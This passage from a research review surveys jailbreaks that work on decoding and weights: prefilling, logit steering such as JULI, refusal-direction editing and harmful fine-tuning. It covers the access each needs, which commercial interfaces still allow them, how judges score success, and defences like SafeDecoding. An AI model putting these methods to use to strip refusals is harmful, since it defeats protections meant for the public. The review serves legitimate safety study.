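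Both kinds of attack may also weaken the same internal signal. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) found that four adversarial attacks all pushed a model's activations away from the refusal direction. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025) found the same when researchers swapped the roles in a chat or moved the picture to an unusual place in the prompt. Neither Bachu and colleagues nor Dubey and colleagues measured this signal, so the link to their results is a guess. Most likely, altered inputs expose a separate gap in safety training, and refusal fails so easily there because it depends on so few internal signals.

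That account is based on experiments with small models. None of the text experiments here that reported success rates used a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and the evidence that extra training can close the gap for images comes only from LLaVA-1.5.

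## What access does each attack need, and who has it?

Most attacks on decoding don't need the model's weights. An attacker can steer a model if they can supply part of its reply and see or estimate the probabilities of the next token, and researchers have done this to commercial models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets every kind of access, so the kind an attack needs matters mainly for models that companies keep on their own servers. Several of those companies have removed the controls that these attacks use from their newer models.

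### A scale of access

From least to most, an attacker might have:

1. the text of the replies, which is what users of a chat app get
2. control of sampling settings such as temperature
3. control of how a reply begins, or of the format it must take
4. the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens
5. the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary
6. the activations, to read or change while the model runs
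7. the weights
8. the memory of the machine that runs the model

The order is only rough, because a company can reveal token probabilities without letting customers choose how a reply begins, and a fine-tuning service lets customers change weights they can't see. Access to memory is different because anyone who has downloaded a model already controls their own machine's memory, so flipping bits is useful mainly against a model on someone else's machine.

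With token probabilities alone, an attacker can see how likely each next token is but can't change the reply. To change it, the attacker also has to choose a token and have the model continue from it, which the table calls *continuation*. This is prefilling repeated throughout the reply.

| Attack | Least access | Other needs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Text replies | A way to recognise a success | 100 replies per request in one test |
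| Looser sampling settings | Sampling settings | A way to recognise a success | 49 to 392 replies per request in tests |
| Prefilling or forced tokens | Reply opening | An opening that suits the model | 1 to 115 replies per request in tests |
| Required format | Reply format | Rules that leave no room for a refusal in words | 1 reply |
| Text-only steering | Text replies and continuation | A small network trained for the target | 283 calls per short reply |
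| JULI | Top 5 probabilities and continuation | A small network trained for the target, and its tokenizer | 1 call per token |
| LINT | Top 500 probabilities | A second model to judge harm | 99.7 seconds |
| Weak-to-strong | All probabilities and continuation | Small safe and unsafe models with the same vocabulary | 1.39 seconds |
| Emulated disalignment | All probabilities and continuation | The base model | 2.32 seconds |
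| Subtracting the refusal direction | Activations | Harmful and harmless requests | Almost nothing per reply |
| Altered input vectors | Input vectors, plus gradients unless the change is random | A target opening, or a suitable amount of noise | A few gradient steps or a few tries |
| Editing the direction out | Weights | Harmful and harmless requests | Under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model |
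| Fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Usually harmful answers to learn from | Training, then 0.70 seconds |
| Flipped bits | The machine's memory | Knowledge of which bits matter | Depends on the hardware |

The times in seconds come from Wang and colleagues, who ran the attacks on Llama-3-8B with two graphics cards. GCG, a prompt attack, took 937 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues compared how much compute the attacks need by counting passes through a model. A forward pass runs the network, and a backward pass computes gradients. By their rough count, searching for a prompt with gradients takes about 1,000 forward passes and 100 backward passes. Fine-tuning takes about 100 backward passes, and trying different decoding settings takes about 10 forward passes. They list weak-to-strong jailbreaking as one forward pass and no backward passes, evidently counting a whole reply as one pass.

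Both comparisons understate what weak-to-strong jailbreaking requires, because they leave out the work of making the small unsafe model. Wang and colleagues list no trainable parameters for the attack because they explicitly assume the attacker already has that model. Zhao and colleagues count zero backward passes, which also excludes the fine-tuning that produced it. That fine-tuning still takes compute, though much less than fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model.

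### Is "white-box" the right label?

Researchers call most of these attacks white-box, even when they don't read or change the weights. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* lists Generation Exploitation as white-box, although the attack changes only the sampling settings. A service that lets customers set the temperature and top-p gives them most of the access this attack needs.

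Zhao and colleagues' threat model for weak-to-strong jailbreaking assumes that the attacker has the target's parameters and runs it locally. Elsewhere they say the attack would also work on a closed model whose owner reveals some of the token logits, though they didn't test this. In their table of attackers' abilities, the attack has no tick for changing the input, the system prompt, the weights or the decoding parameters. It changes the probability of each token, which the table doesn't list.

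In these papers, "white-box" describes the access researchers had during the experiment, which may be more than the attack needs. Researchers download a model because it is convenient, and that gives them full access to it. A company deciding which controls to offer its customers needs to know the minimum access each attack requires.

For logit arithmetic, the least access is well short of the weights. Suppose a service returns the probability $p(v)$ of every possible next token and accepts a partly written reply. A customer can calculate a correction $b(v)$ on their own computer and draw the next token from

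$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\, e^{b(v)}$$

The customer then adds that token to the reply and sends the extended reply back. This has the same result as changing the logits on the company's server. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the correction comes from the two small models, which the attacker can run at home.

### From 500 probabilities to five

According to Wang and colleagues, real services usually return at most the 20 most likely tokens rather than the whole vocabulary, and Gemini returned five. That is too few for the original form of LINT, a 2023 attack that needs the 500 most likely tokens. LINT regenerates parts of a reply many times and keeps the versions that a second model scores as most harmful. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the five most likely tokens on Llama-3-8B, its average harm score fell from 3.77 to 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 5.

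Their own attack, JULI, works with five. It replaces the pair of helper models with one small network, $F$, which takes the target's log probabilities as its input and returns a correction for each token:

$$\log p' = \log p + F(\log p)$$

up to the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The network has about ten million trainable parameters, under 1% of the target's number, and Wang and colleagues trained it on 100 harmful questions with answers. Tokens outside the top five all get the same low value.

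Such a small network can't hold much knowledge about how to cause harm. When Wang and colleagues let it write replies without adding the target's own probabilities, it produced gibberish, so the information has to come from the target. To show that it is there, they fed several aligned models harmful answers one token at a time. More than 85% of the time, the next token of the answer was among the model's five most likely. The figure is high partly because the model had already read the harmful answer up to that point, and much of any text is easy to predict from what comes before. Still, it shows why five probabilities can be enough once a reply is under way.

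Wang and colleagues measured how much each restriction weakened the attack on Llama-3-8B. Besides the usual harm score, they used an information score, which is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 5, of how informative and usable the reply was.

| What the attack could use | Harm score | Information score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| 5 most likely tokens | 3.12 | 2.21 |
| 10 most likely tokens | 3.02 | 2.09 |
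| 50 most likely tokens | 3.64 | 2.67 |
| All tokens | 4.09 | 3.05 |
| All tokens and the model's output weights | 4.57 | 3.44 |

The last two rows show how much white-box access helps. Access to the weights raised the harm score by about half a point, but the attack mostly worked without it. Limiting the attack to the probabilities of five tokens lowered the score by about one more point. Wang and colleagues call the loss from these restrictions insignificant, which understates it, since the information score fell by more than a quarter between all tokens and five. The small difference between five and ten tokens is probably noise, because the harm score ranged from 3.35 to 3.73 when they repeated one version of the attack with different random seeds.

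They then attacked two of Google's commercial models through the company's own interface:

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash: harm / information | Gemini 2.5 Pro: harm / information |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.02 / 0.06 |
| Prefilled agreement | 2.09 / 1.29 | 1.91 / 1.21 |
| FlipAttack, which disguises the prompt | 3.13 / 1.33 | 2.52 / 1.38 |
| JULI | 2.52 / 1.74 | 4.19 / 3.19 |

JULI did far better than the other methods on the Pro model. On Flash the results were mixed, since FlipAttack had a higher harm score than JULI. Wang and colleagues suggest that JULI works best on models with more knowledge, because it draws on the target's knowledge. That is plausible, but two models aren't enough to establish it.

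The comparison with prefilling may also overstate JULI's advantage. Wang and colleagues prefilled a short, general phrase of agreement. Struppek and colleagues found that other openings work much better, so a different one might have narrowed the gap.

Besides the five probabilities, JULI needed Google's interface to continue a partly written reply at each step. The attackers also had to know how Gemini divides text into tokens, which they did because Gemini shares a tokenizer with Gemma, Google's open-weight family. The small network didn't transfer well between models. One trained on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 1.98 for harm on the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 4.09 for one trained on that version.

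### From five probabilities to none

A company could respond by hiding the probabilities. But random samples reveal them too, only more slowly. If someone asks for the next token $K$ times from the same point and token $v$ comes up $c_v$ times, they can estimate its probability as

$$\hat{p}(v) = \frac{c_v + \kappa/|\mathcal{V}|}{K + \kappa}$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\kappa$ sets how much probability to spread evenly over all tokens, including those that never came up. With 40 samples, a token with a 10% probability fails to appear only about 1.5% of the time, while a token with a 1% probability fails to appear 67% of the time. The estimate is therefore decent for likely tokens and poor for rare ones.

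In *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attack that feeds these estimated probabilities to the same kind of small network that JULI uses. They measured how much the missing information weakened the attack on Qwen3-32B, which can also supply its real probabilities. The harm score was 4.06 with the real probabilities, 3.03 with the estimates, and 1.50 with little more than the raw counts. Replacing the even spread with guesses from a much smaller Qwen model raised the score to 3.90, nearly as high as with the real probabilities. Small models from other families helped less or not at all.

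When it sampled at every token, the attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash made an average of 4,000 calls for each reply of at most 80 tokens. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced this by training a second model to estimate whether the reply so far had turned harmful. If it had, the attack let Gemini continue normally, and it sampled only where Gemini still seemed likely to refuse. Calls fell to 283 per reply, and the harm score fell from 3.96 to 3.58. This version changed the probabilities at only about 5% of positions, or roughly four tokens in a reply of 80, which fits the evidence that a few tokens determine most refusals.

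They compared the cheaper version with four attacks on the prompt, across four models and three sets of requests, using both the harm score and the information score. It came first in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Many of the margins were small, but they were larger on Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the attack scored about 3.6 for harm on every set and the best prompt attack scored between 1.8 and 3.0.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every model, including itself. More importantly, none of the four rival attacks could supply part of the reply. The study lacks the obvious comparison with ordinary prefilling, which uses the same interface and needs one call instead of 283. It therefore shows that steering from text alone is possible, but not that it is worth the extra calls.

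Only the number of probabilities required has fallen, from 500 to five and then to none in about three years. JULI and the text-only attack still depend on continuation.

### What commercial services offer

Paying developers who used a company's models through its programming interface used to get more control than people using a chat app. As recently as July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that one of Google's services would show developers the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. Anthropic offered prefilling too, except when the model's extended reasoning was switched on.

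The newer models offer much less access. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p and doesn't return log probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says the available settings differ between models, especially the newer reasoning models. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 that changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject requests that use those settings or a prefilled reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted changed sampling settings in November.

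Google has made similar changes. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, and a request that ends with a partly written reply returns an error. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* also rules out prefilling. Schmalbach, a software developer who summarised Google's migration guide, reports that future generations will return an error when a request includes those sampling settings. Until then, ignoring them could mislead researchers, because someone who tests Gemini 3.6 Flash at ten temperatures will get ten results from the same temperature.

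Token probabilities seem to be disappearing too, though much of the evidence here comes from developers' complaints. A post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the two newer models didn't. In another, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports losing them on two preview models that used to return them. On OpenAI's forum, a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the company's reasoning models have lacked them since the first, o1-preview. But a developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* still got some from GPT-5.1.

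Customers have kept more of their control over the format of replies. Anthropic still offers structured outputs, which make a reply follow a set layout, and Google recommends them as a replacement for prefilling, according to Schmalbach. Zhang, Lu and Li exploited this kind of control by requiring replies to be valid code. A model can still refuse if the layout has fields for ordinary text, so the risk depends on how tightly customers can restrict what goes in those fields.

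#### Why did the companies withdraw these controls?

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the changes described here without giving a reason. In a Google forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, someone who appears to be on Google's staff explains that the company simplified its newer interface to return a single best answer, so the missing probabilities are intentional. The reply doesn't mention jailbreaks.

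Anthropic may have another reason to stop developers from changing the sampling settings. It watermarks text from some models, and it warns in its release notes that text from Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if a developer changes those settings. This motive is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't connect the restriction to the watermark.

### Who is left with access?

A developer's restrictions on an open-weight model apply only to the developer's own service. Moonshot AI doesn't let customers change the temperature, top-p or number of replies on the newest model in its documentation, but it publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can run them with different rules. Wang, Li and colleagues could draw repeated samples from Kimi K2.5 and supply partial replies through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers. They could do the same with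 the GLM and Qwen models in their study. A determined attacker could also download any of these three models and remove its refusals directly.

JULI and the text-only attack were tested on only one closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google deprecated it in October and named Gemini 3.6 Flash as its replacement (Google, 2026). The new model does not continue a partly written reply, so neither attack would work on it as published, whether or not Google intended to block them.

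Customers of such a service can still ask the same question many times and, where the company offers it, restrict the output format or fine-tune a model. Without prefilling, they have to wait for a useful opening to come up by chance, which takes $1/p$ replies on average if the opening has probability $p$. At the typical odds Li and Liu measured for the first token of Llama-3.2-1B, this would be about 330,000 replies, compared with one for an attacker who can write the opening.

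## How much does a jailbroken model really give an attacker?

A jailbreak can give an attacker anything from nonsense to nearly all the information the model can provide. Some attacks get past refusal but make the model much worse at the task, while others barely reduce its performance. Many published success rates don't distinguish between these outcomes because they measure whether the model answered, not how good the answer was.

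Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its developers had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 and shown the start of what looked like bomb instructions. Souly and colleagues found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the full versions contained no usable information about explosives.

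### Two scores for the same replies

When Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested forced tokens in 2023, they used a language model to judge harm and also counted the replies that agreed to the request and contained no word from a list of negative words. The table gives both scores for the two prompt attacks they used as baselines.

| Model | Asking for an agreeable opening: harmful | Asking for an agreeable opening: no negative words | GCG: harmful | GCG: no negative words |
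|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 87% | 28% | 77% | 73% |
| ChatGLM2 | 54% | 56% | 21% | 63% |
| Marcoroni | 64% | 82% | 50% | 95% |
| Llama-2-LoRA | 24% | 81% | 41% | 95% |

Asking for an agreeable opening looks, by the first score, far more effective on Vicuna than on the Llama 2 model, but far less effective by the second. Which attack looks better on Vicuna also depends on the score.

Models sometimes gave harmful content along with a disclaimer, which the word list counted as a failed attack. A reply can also avoid every word on the list without helping the attacker. In one example, the model treated stray words in the GCG string as part of the request and wrote a harmless practice script instead of a malicious one.

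The word list is an especially poor test of the researchers' own attack, which replaces certain negative words as the model writes. On Vicuna, adding word replacement to a forced opening raised the share of replies without negative words from 41% to 92%, but raised the share classified as harmful only from 81% to 91%. Much of the first increase probably came from removing words on the list.

### How well do automated judges match people?

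Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies, produced by 17 jailbreaks on four models, and compared their ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching rated the replies 0.48 higher than the people did, on average. Its ranking of the 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it ranked highest tended to be among the less useful.

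Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether a reply refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

All three quantities run from 0 to 1, so an incoherent reply scores zero even if it doesn't refuse. This judge's average error was 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. But the formula doesn't account for whether a convincing answer is correct.

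Wang and colleagues checked the harm and information scores they used for JULI against ratings by two of the researchers, who read 120 replies.

| Measure of agreement | Harm score and people | Information score and people | One person and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

A high correlation only requires two sets of scores to rise and fall together, while Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same score, beyond what chance would produce. The harm score ranked the replies roughly correctly but was often wrong, usually too high. It averaged 2.88, compared with 1.88 for the information score and 1.48 for the human ratings. Part of that gap may come from the scales, since the harm score can't fall below 1. The harm scores are more useful for comparing attacks than for judging how dangerous a reply is. The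 human check was also small, and the raters knew the project well.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of judges, running six of them on the same two sets of human-labelled replies. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of replies in one set and 95% in the other, compared with 90% and 93% for StrongREJECT. JailbreakRadar's judge did noticeably worse, although it had done well in Chu and colleagues' own check. Its two results aren't directly comparable, because Mu ran most of the judges on a single open-weight model instead of the models their developers had used.

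A judge's errors also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured success rate as

$$\text{measured} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, $t$ is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and $f$ is the share of failures that it counts as successes. One of the judges in Mu's study, from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate on a set of 330 replies. The published figures imply that it detected 55 of the 73 real successes and wrongly counted 30 of the 257 failures, so $t$ is about 0.75 and $f$ about 0.12. With those values, an attack that truly succeeds 5% of the time would measure 15%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would measure 63%. The second attack works sixteen times as often but looks only about four times as good.

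Researchers could correct for this if $t$ and $f$ were constant, but they vary with the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, an error they rarely made on other models. Mu's two sets also contain only replies to prompt attacks. Forced openings and high temperatures produce other kinds of text, on which the same judges might make different mistakes. Papers also differ in their requests and number of tries, so readers can learn little about which attack is stronger by comparing success rates from different papers.

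### Tracking logits instead of counting successes

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose recording how a jailbreak unfolds as well as whether it succeeds. At each step $t$ of a reply, they calculate

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

where each $\mu$ is the average of the ten highest logits among tokens from a list of words associated with complying or refusing. This is similar to the gap that Li and Liu measured at the first token, with the sign reversed, but Park and colleagues follow it through the whole reply.

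The experiment covered three prompt attacks on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests for each pairing of attack and model. The average of $S_t$ over the first five tokens was higher for a random successful attack than for a random failed one 77% of the time. Searching the finished reply for refusal keywords did about equally well, at 75%. Among failed attacks, 40% began with the logits favouring compliance and then shifted towards refusal on average over the rest of the reply, compared with 8% of successful ones.

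To compare different models, Park and colleagues rescale the averages:

$$\text{position} = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Here $M$ is the average of $S_t$ over successful attacks, all harmful requests, or harmless requests in the same attack format. A position of 0 means the successful attacks resemble typical harmful requests, and 1 means they resemble harmless ones. One attack succeeded on 55% of requests to Llama 3.1 and 58% of requests to Qwen2.5, but the positions during the reply were 0.84 and 0.31. The successful attacks looked much more like harmless requests on Llama than on Qwen, though the size of this difference is uncertain and Qwen's position wasn't clearly different from zero.

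The method works poorly for attacks that nearly always succeed. The average over all harmful requests includes the successful ones, so

$$M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}} = (1-\text{success rate})\,(M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{failed}})$$

As the success rate approaches 100%, the position approaches zero whatever happened during the reply, which would limit what the method could reveal about prefilling on many open-weight models. The method also needs the logits of specific words, and a service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens would omit nearly all of them. Park and colleagues didn't test attackers who change the logits themselves. Anyone studying those attacks would have to record the logits before the change.

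The method still needs a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. On the same replies, three automated judges gave success rates of 33%, 40% and 43%. Two of the researchers labelled 240 replies by hand and put 108 of them in a middle category, ambiguous or partial. They had deliberately included many replies on which the judges disagreed, so the share would be lower in an ordinary sample. Still, many jailbreaks seem to produce something between a refusal and an answer.

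### The jailbreak tax

It's hard to measure how much worse a jailbroken model performs, because few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the fraction of the original accuracy that the model loses:

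$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy covers only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Before the researchers made it refuse, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, cut this accuracy by up to 91%, to about 8%. Fine-tuning the refusal away reduced accuracy very little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

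Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy when the refusals came from a model's own safety training. When Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Two attacks got it to answer over 99% of the problems, but some attacks reduced its accuracy by as much as 26%.

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 prompt attacks on Anthropic's own models, using five sets of mostly biology-related questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Nikolić and colleagues had compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the more capable ones didn't lose less. The attacks may explain the difference, since 19 of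 the 28 that Zhu and colleagues tested used ciphers, and the stronger models could decode some that Haiku couldn't. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning, and it rose with the amount of text the attack added to the prompt. Attacks on decoding or weights add no text, so they might cause a smaller loss, but Zhu and colleagues tested none of them.

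### What do prefilling and weight editing cost?

How much accuracy a model loses to prefilling depends largely on whether it still reasons before it answers. Struppek and colleagues tested this by prefilling answers to harmless questions with the same kinds of opening they used in their attacks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. When prefilling made it skip its reasoning, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost every kind of opening. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell by an average of 14.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models kept reasoning as usual and lost little or nothing on MATH-500 with most openings.

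An attacker can avoid most of the loss on GPT-OSS too. Struppek and colleagues wrote an opening specifically for this model that left its reasoning in place. The opening succeeded on 92.2% of harmful requests, as many as the best method that skipped the reasoning, and lowered the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points.

Editing the refusal direction out of the weights also seems to preserve most abilities. Arditi and colleagues found little change on standard tests of knowledge, science and school mathematics, but the edited models consistently did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of those questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so the drop may partly reflect lost caution rather than lost knowledge. Steering with other models' probabilities can also preserve ability, since the steered model in Lu and colleagues' mathematics test showed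 no jailbreak tax.

Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare harmful replies from prefilled and edited models and judge which were clearer, more complete and more detailed. It chose the prefilled model's reply 86.9% of the time for GPT-OSS, but the edited model's reply 85.8% of the time for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The GPT-OSS result is a little surprising, since prefilling had hurt GPT-OSS most on mathematics. But the harmful requests needed little reasoning, and GPT-5.2 wasn't judging whether the answers were right.

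### Are the harmful answers correct?

None of these studies systematically checked whether the answers to dangerous requests would work. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be largely correct, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That inference is reasonable for Qwen3-Next, which lost little accuracy under prefilling. It is less reliable for attacks that skip a model's reasoning, and it can be badly wrong for attacks on the prompt, as the jailbreak tax shows.

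A jailbroken model's answers are easier to check when they contain private data. Zhang, Guo and colleagues asked four models for the email addresses and phone numbers of 50 people. They counted the attack as successful if the reply contained any text in the form of an email address or phone number. By that measure, it succeeded on 88% to 100% of the requests, but only some of the details were real.

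There is also little evidence on tasks that require expertise or many steps. Struppek and colleagues used general requests and left out specialised technical ones. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% of its performance on one agentic task when given jailbreak prompts. The model had no refusals to overcome, so the jailbreak text itself must have caused the loss. Small errors may add up over a long task. However, the test covered only some of the team's prompt attacks, and there is no equivalent figure for prefilling or edited weights.

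Even a correct answer may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the replies would be safe. A high score on their test shows that a model will help, but that help may save an attacker no more than an hour of searching.

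## Which defences survive when others control the decoding or the weights?

Defences that run during decoding protect a model only while the defender operates it, because anyone who runs their own copy can leave them out. Developers can instead train a defence into the weights, so that every copy has it. Several defences of this kind stop simple prefilling or one type of weight edit, but researchers have bypassed them with other attacks. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data might give longer-lasting protection, though it can prevent only some kinds of harm.

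### Defences that only the operator can run

A company that serves a model can steer its decoding towards refusal, with much the same arithmetic that attackers use to steer it away. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed that when a jailbreak prompt worked on Vicuna, the most likely first token began an agreeable answer, but tokens that begin refusals were still among the top candidates. Raising the probability of those tokens could therefore bring the refusal back.

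To find that direction, Xu and colleagues made a more cautious copy of the model by fine-tuning it on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. Both versions then predict each of the first two tokens of a reply. The program collects tokens that rank highly in both lists, going further down the lists until it has at least five, and gives each one the score

$$p'(v) = p(v) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{cautious}}(v) - p(v)\big)$$

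before rescaling the scores to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives an answer token a probability of 0.60 and a refusal token 0.40, while the cautious copy gives them 0.45 and 0.55. With $\alpha = 3$, the value used in the tests, the new probabilities are 0.15 and 0.85. If the two versions disagree more strongly, the answer token's score falls below zero, and a program would have to treat that as ruling the token out. After two tokens the original model writes the rest of the reply alone.

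The defence cut the success rates of six prompt attacks on Vicuna from 40–100% to 0–9%, as measured by keyword matching. GPT-4's harm scores fell from 3.6–4.9 to 1.1–1.4 out of 5. The defence added 7% to the time per token and lowered a standard score for conversation by about 1%. Its main weakness is that two tokens may not be enough. In 31 of 250 replies (12%), the model began by refusing and then agreed to help, though Xu and colleagues call these cases rare.

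In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the intervention to a single token. When Llama-2-7B-Chat refused a set of 50 harmful requests, it began every refusal with the word "I". Their defence collects the first tokens of a model's refusals and starts every reply with one of them, so the defender is prefilling the reply. Many helpful answers also start with "I", which may be why the method does little harm to ordinary use. Gu and colleagues report that it substantially reduced harmful replies across prompt attacks on four models, with almost no delay.

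#### Borrowing caution from another model

SafeDecoding needs two models with the same vocabulary, which rules out many useful pairings. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed AlignBeam to remove this restriction, mainly for models that have lost some of their safety training through fine-tuning for a field such as medicine or finance. AlignBeam pairs the main model with a small, safe model from another family. It turns each of the small model's 50 most likely tokens into text, looks the text up in the main model's vocabulary, and averages the two models' probabilities. About 12% of the tokens have no single counterpart, and the default version drops them. AlignBeam usually uses the averaged probabilities for the first six tokens of three candidate replies. The main model then finishes the replies, and a third model picks the safest.

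With AlignBeam, the average refusal rate on AdvBench across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rose from 38% to 92%. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, it rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 21%, and the finance model refused fewer of those requests than before. AlignBeam also increased refusals of harmless questions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 6% of one set of questions that merely sound dangerous to refusing 40%. Generation took about five times as long, or twice as long with a single candidate and no judge.

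A refusal at the start makes a safe reply more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one. The mathematics model had the same problem that Xu and colleagues had seen. When Chawla and colleagues mixed six tokens, it wrote a refusal and then answered anyway, so they had to mix the first 20.

They also compared AlignBeam with Llama Guard, used as a separate filter on either the prompts or the replies. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the filter blocked 99% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94% for AlignBeam, but it also blocked about 35% of a set of difficult but harmless requests, compared with 22% for AlignBeam. Unlike defences that change the first few tokens, a filter on replies reads the finished text, so in principle it can catch a harmful answer even if the attacker supplied the opening.

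#### Adjusting the input

Another 2026 defence leaves the decoding alone and changes the vectors that stand for the user's words. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, treat the whole system as a function $\Phi(X)$, where $X$ holds the embeddings of the prompt and $\Phi$ is the harm score that OpenAI's moderation filter gives to the resulting reply. They can't calculate a gradient through an outside filter, so they estimate one by trying small random changes $U_i$:

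$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the changes. Changes that make the reply more harmful contribute positively to $g$, and the method moves the embeddings the other way. This nearly eliminated flagged replies in five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, usually within two steps. The adjusted vectors still decoded to the original words, as they did in Li and colleagues' attack on embeddings. The same small region around a prompt therefore contains both inputs that a model refuses and inputs that it answers.

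The results probably overstate the benefit, because the method was optimised to pass the same filter that scored its replies. A reply could pass the filter and still be harmful. Each step also requires the model to write several extra replies.

#### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

A company that offers fine-tuning runs the training software itself, so it can limit how customers' data changes the model. Without such limits, a model can quickly stop refusing harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights and to 87.9% after six. The updates changed the first few tokens of the reply most.

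Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a milder version of the same effect. An aligned model is very confident about the polite phrases that open its answers, so training examples that skip those phrases produce large gradients at the first few positions, where the model has also learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues suggest this is one reason ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety.

Their remedy limits how far training can move the first five tokens. If training has made a token $r$ times as likely as it was in the aligned model, the method multiplies the usual gradient by

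$$\frac{2}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

This is a simplified form of their expression. The factor starts at 1, when $r=1$. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the factor is 0.02 if $\beta = 2$ and 0.89 if $\beta = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later tokens, so the opening soon stops changing while the rest of the reply can still adapt.

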